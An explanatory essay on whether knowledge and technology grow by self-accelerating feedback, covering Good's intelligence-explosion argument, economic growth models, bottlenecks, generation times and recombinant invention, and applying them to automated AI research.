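# Does the history of knowledge and technology show self-accelerating progress?

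## What it means for progress to accelerate itself

Self-accelerating progress is growth in knowledge or technology that speeds up because of what people have already discovered or built. A faster computer, for example, helps engineers design an even faster one. Scholars disagree about how much such feedback loops have mattered. Some argue that discoveries have sped up further discovery for much of human history. Others argue that each discovery depends on so many people, tools, institutions and fields that no single loop stays strong for long. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now help with AI research, and some researchers expect *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system helps produce a better successor, which then helps produce the next.

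### Good's argument and the appeal to history

The best-known argument for a runaway process comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on an unstated step, that the design process repeats, with each machine building a more capable one.

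Ord retells a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows how repeated speedups could grow without limit. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of doubling computer speeds, and that the first doubling takes two years. These systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to four years, so speed in the model becomes infinite at the end of year four.

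The model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead needs twice as much thought as the last, the researchers' greater speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two years. If each needs three times as much as the last, progress slows down. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in general terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input that nothing else can replace.

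It matters who is right because very fast AI progress could be dangerous. Ord warns that capabilities could outrun safety research and society's ability to respond, that larger jumps between models would leave less chance to learn from the weaker ones, and that a lead of a few months could become decisive. Some of these dangers would arise even without an explosion. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

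Nobody has observed a self-improving machine loop from start to finish, so both sides look for evidence in history. Those who expect an explosion can point to the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the very long run, the human population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population's size. The futurist Ray Kurzweil believed that long-run data already showed growth faster than exponential.

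Sceptics also appeal to history. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that past periods of rapid growth often levelled off, and that researchers have had to work ever harder for each further gain. *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), an essay on the website of the AI researcher François Chollet, goes further and claims that science advances roughly linearly although the number of scientists has grown exponentially. The essay suggests that physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years, but more or less admits that this is an impression rather than a measurement. Chollet later described civilisation as a self-improving system that progresses at a roughly linear pace. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a post on Florent Crivello's blog, replies that "we've already gone exponential".

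Three separate questions run through this exchange:

1. Did progress accelerate?
2. If it did, did its own output cause the acceleration?
3. Would the same loop operate among AI systems?

Evidence that progress sped up does not show that progress caused the speedup, which may have come from something outside it, such as a change in climate or law. Suppose, though, that better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That would be a real loop, but it would be weak evidence about machines unless something in AI research plays the part that population played in history.

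### The shapes of growth

A simple equation makes these disagreements more exact. Let A stand for the technology level, an index of how much people can produce, or how well they can do a task, with given inputs. Write dA/dt for the amount by which A rises in a year. Then suppose that

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here k sets the general pace, and p, the *feedback exponent*, sets how strongly the current level of technology affects the speed of further improvement. Ord uses the same equation with r in place of p.

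When p is 0, the level has no effect on the speed, and A grows linearly, by the same amount each year. When p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. When p is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When p is above 1, A grows *hyperbolically*, by a percentage that rises with A, and reaches infinity at a finite date.

These cases diverge even when every curve starts at A = 1 with k = 0.01 a year, and so initially grows at 1% a year.

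| Feedback exponent | First three doublings, in years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (linear) | 100, 200, 400 | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| p = 0.5 | 83, 117, 166 | Each doubling takes 41% longer |
| p = 0.9 | 72, 77, 82 | Each doubling takes 7% longer |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 69, 69, 69 | Doublings stay the same length |
| p = 1.1 (hyperbolic) | 67, 62, 58 | A reaches infinity at year 1,000 |
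| p = 2 (hyperbolic) | 50, 25, 12.5 | A reaches infinity at year 100 |

Throughout the table, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 2 the factor is one half, so the doublings take 50 years, 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, for a total of 100 years. Most of the rise in hyperbolic growth therefore comes near the end. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

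In the rows for 0.9 and 1.1, the two curves stay close together for the first century and a half, although one slows down for ever and the other goes to infinity. They could easily be mistaken for each other in a noisy record, and this difficulty affects all the historical evidence. Ord makes the same point about AI, where behaviour near the border depends on very fine differences and the available measurements are rough.

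No value of p produces *double-exponential* growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. This happens when dA/dt = k·A·log A. With k at 0.01 and a start from A = 2 (at A = 1 the logarithm is zero, so A would never grow), the successive doublings take about 69, 41, 29 and 22 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, but their sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. Ord suggests that such a law could arise if A were the number of AI researchers at work and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form to the hyperbola because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

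Doubling times can therefore shorten without growth being hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises every month, but the measure stays finite at every date.

The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is called a *finite-time singularity*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to get there, and treats the date as a sign that some force missing from the model must take over before then. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. A hyperbola can still accurately describe a long stretch of history before it fails, just as an exponential can describe the early spread of an animal population that later runs out of food. Ord also shows that if each pass through the feedback loop takes at least some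 fixed minimum time, the quantity cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gain per pass, because only finitely many passes fit before that date.

Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units that A gains in a year, from relative growth, the percentage it gains. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. At 2% a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which few people would call an explosion. The dispute about runaway progress concerns acceleration in the relative sense, meaning a rise in the percentage growth rate.

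### Feedback loops and rising inputs

Cunningham and colleagues observe that if "recursive self-improvement" means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could cover nearly all technology since the dawn of humanity. They therefore distinguish several ideas that writers on AI often conflate. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. *Self-sustaining acceleration* exists when the growth rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Under these definitions, double-exponential growth would be self-sustaining acceleration but not an intelligence explosion.

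The row for p = 0.5 shows a loop without acceleration. When A has risen from 1 to 4, the yearly gain has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, so better technology does help produce more technology. But the base is now four times as large, so the growth rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. For a loop to speed up growth by itself, a 1% rise in the level has to raise the yearly gain by more than 1%, which is what p above 1 means. Even fully automating research does not guarantee this, because the problems could get harder faster than the machines improve.

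The opposite mistake is to see acceleration and infer a loop strong enough to cause it. Suppose that the yearly gain depends on the number of researchers, L, as well as on the level of technology:

dA/dt = k·L·A^0.5

If A again starts at 1 with k = 0.01, and L starts at 1 but grows by 2% a year for reasons unrelated to A, the first four doublings of A take about 49, 32, 25 and 22 years. Someone who saw only the curve for A might well mistake it for the start of a hyperbola. But if L stops growing after the fourth doubling, the next two take about 25 and 36 years. The extra researchers caused the acceleration, and technology's effect on its own growth was too weak to sustain it alone.

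Computer chips are a real case in which research inputs rose along with output. Moore's law describes a doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Thorstad cites an economic study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the industry kept up this pace between 1971 and 2014 only through enormous increases in research labour and capital, while semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

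Whether a growing input counts as "outside" depends on what made it grow. If technology raised the population and the population supplied the researchers, then the growth of L belongs to the loop, and p has to include it. A historian who counts population as part of the loop may find self-acceleration in the same centuries where an economist who holds it fixed finds none, and both can be right. The choice of boundary matters just as much for AI. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing whether AI progress would still speed up if human labour and the computing power for training were both held fixed. They also consider a wider loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computing power. A loop that passes such a test may later fail it, since its strength can fall as the easy improvements run out.

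### What each kind of evidence can show

Every test of acceleration needs a scale for A, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Computer chess has improved roughly linearly in Elo points, which is equivalent to improving exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. A percentage growth rate has a definite meaning only when the units do, as with tonnes of grain or calculations per second.

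With that caution, each kind of evidence can in principle settle part of the question. Long series of population, output and productivity can show whether and when growth rates rose, but cannot by themselves show why. Performance curves, which follow the cost or speed of a single technology, can show whether its improvement accelerated on a stated scale. Figures for research productivity, the percentage growth that a unit of research effort yields, can separate the effect of existing knowledge from that of more researchers. Experiments, including natural experiments in which people lost contact with one another, can show whether a group's size and connections cause it to discover more. Case histories of tools that helped to make better tools can trace a feedback loop step by step and identify the outside inputs it needed. Measurements of AI research can test for the loop in AI itself, though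 Ord warns that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how those returns will change.

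## Growth models: when ideas speed up the making of ideas

Economists who study long-run growth have tried to explain what determines the feedback exponent p. Their models start from an unusual property of ideas, called *nonrivalry*. Only one farmer can use a particular plough at a time, but every farmer in the world can use its design at once.

Because ideas are nonrival, a discovery is worth more in a larger economy. A plough that saves each farmer an hour a day saves a thousand hours among a thousand farmers and a million hours among a million, but someone has to invent it only once. Likewise, a country that doubles its workers, land and machines can run a second copy of everything it already does and produce twice as much without new ideas. If it also finds better ideas, its output more than doubles.

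In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built this property into a model in which firms pay for research because they expect to profit from it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe its basic mechanism as the addition of new kinds of work to the old. In a simplified form, new ideas arrive according to

dA/dt = δ·L·A

where L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. Every researcher can draw on the whole stock of ideas, so the yearly gain is proportional to A. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ·L. If L stays fixed, technology grows exponentially and p is exactly 1.

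In this model, if L doubles from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, growth should also double, for example from 2% a year to 4%. A steadily growing research workforce should therefore make growth accelerate forever. But during the twentieth century, rich countries multiplied their researchers many times over without any comparable rise in growth.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation:

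dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time may pursue the same discovery or spend time coordinating with one another. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 68% more new ideas in a year.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 0 and λ is 1, the equation is Romer's. When β is between 0 and 1, better technology still increases the yearly gain, but by a smaller percentage than technology has risen. When β is 1, the help researchers get from existing knowledge exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the problems, and A rises by the same amount each year. When β is above 1, the yearly gain shrinks.

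With L fixed, the feedback exponent is therefore 1 − β. Any positive β puts it below 1, so a constant number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Technology never stops improving in this model, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before, which is 41% longer if β is 0.5 and eight times as long if β is 3.

More researchers can make up the difference. The growth rate of technology is δ·L^λ·A^(−β), and it stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. This gives a simple rule:

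growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*. If it equals one half, a research workforce that grows by 2% a year keeps technology growing at 1% a year. A one-off doubling of the workforce speeds up progress, but the growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level, leaving technology 41% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Economists call such models *semi-endogenous* because research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model that also includes saving, which mainly affects the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. Growth in that model can also come in cycles. A large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to produce that innovation drops sharply. Knowledge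 then declines, innovation becomes easier again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction.

### Population as part of the loop

Growth models don't have to treat population growth as an outside input. According to Ord, Jones himself suggested in 1995 that technology had made the exponential rise in population possible, and that this rise had in turn driven technology. Michael Kremer had already built a model on a stronger version of this idea in 1993, and the model takes only a few steps to derive.

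The first step concerns food. Because land is limited, each extra farmer adds less to the harvest than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the harvest equals A·L^0.5, where L now stands for the whole population. Four times as many people on the same land then grow only twice as much food. Suppose also that whenever people have more food than they need to survive, the population grows until the surplus is gone. If each person needs one unit of food, the population settles where A·L^0.5 = L, so L = A². Doubling the level of technology, A, therefore lets the land feed four times as many people.

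The second step concerns ideas. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, Romer's equation applies with the whole population as researchers, and technology grows at the rate δ·L. Since L equals A², the population always grows at twice that rate, 2δ·L. The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size:

dL/dt = 2δ·L²

A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. A different assumption about land would change the number in front of δ, but the growth rate would still be proportional to population. Kremer then looked for the same pattern in estimates of world population and in regions that had long been isolated from one another.

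The loop can survive even if ideas get harder to find. Putting L = A² into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·A^(1+2λ−β)

The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ/β is above one half. Progress in this model can accelerate even though each idea is harder to find than the last, because a 1% gain in technology eventually increases the number of people looking for new ideas by about 2%.

Falling fertility breaks the loop. The second step works only if extra food leads to a larger population, but as countries grew rich over the past two centuries, their people began to have fewer children. Better technology then raised living standards instead of population. Once L no longer rises with A, the exponent drops back to 1 − β.

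Technological growth can switch abruptly from speeding up to slowing down when the population stops growing. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and technology starts at A = 1, initially growing 1% a year. While the population follows technology, the first two doublings take 50 and 25 years. If the population then stops growing, the third doubling takes 25 years rather than 12.5, and the fourth takes 50 years rather than about six. A society can delay the slowdown by moving a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

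### Machines in place of people

Machines that can do research could restore the missing link, because a rise in technology would once more produce a rise in L. Let C be the computing power available for AI research, and let A now be the efficiency of the software, measured as the amount of research labour that each unit of computing power yields. The total research labour is then L = C·A. Jones's equation becomes

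dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the exponent p is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1.

Software that is 10% more efficient provides 10% more machine researchers. If returns exceed this threshold of 1, the extra researchers eventually raise efficiency by more than another 10%, and each round of improvement is larger than the last. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, p is 1.3 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If β is 1.2 instead, p is 0.6 and each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before, even though machines do all the research.

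This threshold is harder to meet than the one in the farming example, where returns above one half were enough. In that example, doubling technology quadrupled the number of possible inventors, whereas doubling software efficiency only doubles the number of machine researchers. However, machine researchers can multiply faster, because copying software takes far less time than raising children.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers usually try to predict whether such a loop would explode by estimating λ/β from past data. If the quality of algorithms grew faster than the research inputs behind it, λ/β was above 1 over that period. But this estimate may not apply to an automated laboratory. Better software could suddenly add thousands of researchers working at the same time, and a large group of similar AI systems might duplicate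 one another's work more than a slowly growing human workforce did, which would make λ lower than in the past.

The equation also leaves out an important part of Good's argument. Ord points out that a rise in A here means more research labour from the same computers, not a more intelligent researcher, so the equation does not model an explosion of intelligence itself. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

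Economists have also considered what happens when machines take over work outside research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. They divide production into tasks, which machines take over from people one by one. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the findings, the tasks people still do may hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu drew attention to the possibility of explosive growth.

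A simple version of the model shows why full automation is so powerful. Suppose machines do all the work, so output equals A·K, where K is the number of machines, and the economy reinvests a fixed share v of its output in new ones. The stock of machines then grows at the rate v·A, which rises whenever technology improves. If the machines also do the research, a larger K speeds up the growth of A, and a higher A speeds up the growth of K. Both reach infinity in finite time for any positive λ, however large β is. In the long run, K^λ rises in proportion to A^(1+β), which more than offsets the factor A^(−β) that represents ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A itself, so the exponent p is 2. This is Kremer's loop with machines in place of people, but the simple model leaves out land, minerals and energy, which could run short. In Kremer's version, the shortage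 of land kept living standards down.

### Loops that run through several fields

Research on AI depends on chips, software, data and money, each of which has its own feedback loops. Two papers from 2026 offer ways to add these loops together.

Cunningham and colleagues draw the quantities as points joined by arrows. The number on each arrow is the percentage by which the quantity at its head rises when the quantity at its tail rises by 1%. Multiplying the numbers along a route from A back to the yearly gain in A gives the strength of that route, and adding up the strengths of all the routes gives the total. If the total exceeds 1, growth accelerates by itself.

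The machine-research equation has two such routes. Existing software affects further improvement directly, with a strength of 1 − β. It also supplies more machine labour, with a strength of 1, which adds to improvement with a strength of λ. The total is 1 − β + λ, the same exponent as before. The method is more useful when the arrows are weaker. Suppose the direct route has a strength of 0.5 and the indirect route has two arrows, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7. The total is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 1.06, and growth accelerates. If the 0.8 arrow weakens to 0.7, the total drops to 0.99 and growth no longer accelerates. A long loop is fragile because one weak arrow weakens the whole route.

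Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study loops between research sectors, which can be explosive even when no sector could accelerate alone. For example, if software and chips each have an exponent of 0.8 on their own level, progress in either alone would gradually slow. But if each also benefits from the other's level with an exponent of 0.5, and the two rise together, the combined exponent is 1.3.

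Their model adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation they fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This result shows how much modest automation elsewhere can add to a software loop. It is less reliable for predicting dates, because small changes in a loop's strength near the threshold can decide whether growth explodes at all.

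### Bottlenecks

The most important objection to these models is that research consists of many tasks, and speeding up some of them may do little for the whole. Consider a project that takes 100 days, of which 90 go into writing code and 10 into an experiment that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold speed-up. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if the coding took no time, the experiment would still take 10 days, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

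If a share s of the original time goes into work that can be accelerated, the overall speedup cannot exceed a factor of 1/(1−s), a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The limit is 2 when s is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%, so most of the potential gain depends on accelerating the last few tasks.

In a whole economy, though, people can sometimes do more of one task to make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). When σ is close to 0, production follows a fixed recipe, and extra flour is useless without extra eggs. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ is well below 1 and usually work with 0.3. Every task is then a "weak link", so if output of any one task is limited, total output stays finite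 even with infinite productivity at all the others.

They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, and everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). This equals Amdahl's 1/(1−s) when σ is one half. The table gives the multiplier for several cases.

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
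|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of costs (about the share of software in US output) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third of costs (about half of all pay) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of costs | 2.2 | 10 | 1,000 |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, perfect automation of a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain is surprisingly small partly because the calculation assumes that everyone who used to do the automated work stays idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would be multiplied by a further 1/(1−s), a 50% increase in this example. The remaining tasks would still limit output, but at a much higher level.

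Bottlenecks also affect whether growth can accelerate. Suppose that research needs both human judgement and machine work, and that a 1% rise in machine work raises total research effort by m per cent. The feedback exponent is then 1 − β + λ·m. If σ is below 1, m shrinks towards zero as machine work becomes abundant and human judgement becomes the scarce input. With λ at 1 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.3 when m is 0.7 but only 0.7 when m has fallen to 0.1. Growth can therefore be explosive at first and slow down later.

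Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses human judgement as an example of a bottleneck. Computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Cunningham and colleagues add other possible bottlenecks in AI research, including data and the computing power for experiments.

The argument is weaker if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti believe automation has worked this way in the past. They estimate that in the main branches of the US economy, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Much of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with the same improvements in machines.

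These figures are tentative. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. If automation actually happened half as fast as they estimated, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their model of the future combines the weak links with a loop in which automation produces more ideas, which in turn produce more automation. They borrow a value of one third for the returns to research. In the version based on the private sector's past, the combined feedback exponent is about 0.95, just short of the threshold. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the version where machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the exponent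 is about 2.06. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

The outcome then depends on whether any task permanently needs a person. If 3% of tasks do, neither version produces an explosion, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the version based on the private sector, the growth figures for this future are indistinguishable for about 75 years from those for the explosive one, in which machines eventually take over every task.

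Davidson and colleagues' six years and Jones and Tonetti's four decades are less contradictory than they seem. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks slow growth, but find that they do not prevent an explosion if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The two groups disagree mainly about how quickly machines will take over the tasks that only people can do now, which cannot be determined from growth theory alone.

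### How long each round takes

Ord raises a different difficulty, which applies even without such bottlenecks. Most of the models above use an equation with a power of A, in which any growth faster than every exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. He shows that this is specific to equations of this form.

His main counterexample is the double-exponential law, dA/dt = A·log A, which overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but the sum of that series has no upper limit. If the logarithm is squared, as in dA/dt = A·(log A)², the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, so A reaches a singularity, becoming infinite at a finite date.

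The difference hardly matters in practice, because progress can still be fast without a singularity. If A starts at 2 and initially grows at 0.7% a year, it reaches a million in about 300 years under the double-exponential law, compared with about 1,900 years under steady exponential growth.

The double-exponential law matters in practice because real feedback comes in rounds rather than continuously. Engineers must finish and train one AI system before it can help with the next, just as children must grow up before they have children of their own. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*.

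Suppose each round adds A² to A, a rule that would produce a singularity in continuous time. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. But if each round takes a year, A is still finite in every year.

Ord proves that such a process reaches a singularity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the first condition, since they never total more than 2. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so no singularity occurs even if A multiplies enormously in every round. If the generation times shrink slightly faster than this, a singularity can occur even when each round adds less than the one before. The outcome therefore depends more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one adds.

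This rules out a literal singularity in Kremer's world, since people take many years to grow up. The limits are less clear for AI. Ord gives examples of loops with very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, while designing a better training method could take months. An AI system might redesign its *scaffold*, the software that organises its work and gives it tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the process, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if the other parts stay the same. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

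He therefore thinks an explosion would plausibly pass through several phases. Technology first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, the rounds shorten and growth accelerates. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. If each round yields a 10% gain and its length falls from a year to a month, growth rises from 10% a year to more than 200%. Growth finally levels off as the possible improvements run out.

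The choice of measure can also create a singularity that means very little. Ord gives the example of a machine whose average time between failures goes to infinity, which on another scale means only that its reliability has reached 100%. Switching between a measure and its logarithm, however, cannot create or remove a singularity, because if one goes to infinity, so does the other.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, likewise call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They observe that frictions in finite systems usually bend the curve into an S-shape long before any singularity. They add that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that nobody yet knows at what point those frictions would take hold.

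## Discovery as recombination: why knowledge may depend on its surroundings

Growth models estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, but they rarely explain where ideas come from. One old answer is that inventors combine existing things into new ones. The incandescent light bulb, for example, combined electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. If every invention can become part of later ones, discovery could be strongly self-reinforcing. But inventors then also depend on the parts, tools and knowledge that other people have supplied, and critics of the intelligence explosion base much of their case on that dependence.

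### More ideas, more combinations

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Ten varieties allow 45 pairs and twenty allow 190, so doubling the number of varieties roughly quadruples the number of possible crosses.

The blog post *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a case in which researchers investigate every pair of ideas once and 1% of the pairs prove useful. They start with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs and yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield another 61. This brings the total to 210, and later rounds raise it to 319, 607, 1,939 and almost 19,000. Growth looks roughly exponential for the first few rounds and then becomes much faster than exponential.

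However, somebody has to test the pairs. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 pairs a year and 1% of them work. It gains one idea a year whether it starts with a thousand ideas or a million, so progress is linear and the feedback exponent p is 0. If every 1% rise in the stock of ideas also lets the laboratory test 1% more pairs, growth is exponential. The growth rate rises only if testing capacity grows faster than the stock of ideas. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones, rather than to come up with more.

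Even unlimited testing might not produce an explosion, because most combinations are worthless. Charles Jones (2022) observes that the chemicals in a child's chemistry set allow more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, or 1,024 for ten ingredients and more than a million for twenty. Technology depends on the best recipe anyone has found, and how good that recipe is depends on how rare very good recipes are.

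Suppose that recipes become half as common with each extra point of quality. The best of 1,024 recipes then scores about 10, and the best of a million scores about 20, so a thousandfold increase in recipes only doubles the quality of the best one. If each ingredient can be either included or left out, 10 ingredients make 1,024 recipes and 20 make about a million. In this example, quality therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, and if that number grows exponentially along with the population, technology does too. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones follows Weitzman in treating the processing of combinations as the limit on growth.

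### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that lie one step away from what already exists the *adjacent possible*. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how quickly people or nature might fill it in. In its simplest form,

M(next step) = M·(1 − μ) + α·(2^M − M − 1)

Here M is the number of different objects, μ is the share that disappears at each step, and α is the share of possible combinations that succeed. The term in brackets is the number of possible combinations of two or more objects.

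If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. With a success rate of 0.01%, the number barely changes for thousands of steps, then shoots up at around step 7,800. This happens because each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next one takes at most half as long to arrive. In continuous time this would produce a singularity, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) likewise derives hyperbolic growth from the formula. When growth comes in separate steps, M stays finite at every step, as Ord's argument about generation times would predict.

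Making combinations harder postpones the explosion without preventing it. Starting from two objects, the number of objects explodes after 18 steps if each additional part makes a combination ten times less likely to succeed, and after 1,392 steps if each makes it a thousand times less likely. Losing old objects makes little difference unless the losses are large enough to wipe out everything. With a 1% success rate, the explosion comes at step 85 without losses, at step 94 if 0.1% of objects disappear at each step, and never if 1% disappear.

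Cortês and colleagues also consider a version in which people improve single objects as well as combining them. Growth is then exponential for a long time before it explodes, and the earlier curve shows no sign of the change. A long record of steady growth therefore cannot rule out a later explosion, but this also makes the theory hard to test, since it fits almost any record that has not exploded yet. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the formula roughly describes the history of human tools over about 2.5 million years, as well as the histories of molecules and living species. Because the formula is flexible enough to fit all three, the fit is weak evidence about what drives any of them.

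In the formula, combinations also happen even if there is no one to make them. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but they leave it for future work. Until someone develops that version, we can't tell from the formula whether an explosion would still happen under Weitzman's limit.

In a 2006 computer experiment, the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak gave a program a simple logic gate and a list of useful tasks for circuits to perform. The program wired parts together at random, kept the circuits that did something useful and added them to its stock of parts. It eventually produced circuits that could add binary numbers, which random wiring from scratch would almost never have found. The complicated circuits depended on simpler ones that had already proved useful,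 so an inventor's surroundings have to supply both parts and uses for the intermediate steps.

### What patents show

Patents provide the largest historical record of combinations. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analyses US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, and the paper treats these codes as the components that inventions combine.

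The study found that 77% of patents combined at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share later fell to about 12%. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but the numbers of patents and new combinations kept growing together. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used.

The record supports the view that most invention is recombination. It also fits Weitzman's limit, because inventors have used only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so a shortage of combinations cannot be holding them back. The number of new combinations has risen in step with the number of patents. It would have risen far faster if inventors had tried a fixed share of all possible combinations each year.

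Inventors also search close to what they know. Before 1930, about half of patents with several technology codes drew all of them from a single broad class. The share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War and has since returned to about half. Even the famous patent on recombinant DNA combined 24 technologies, 20 of them from the same class.

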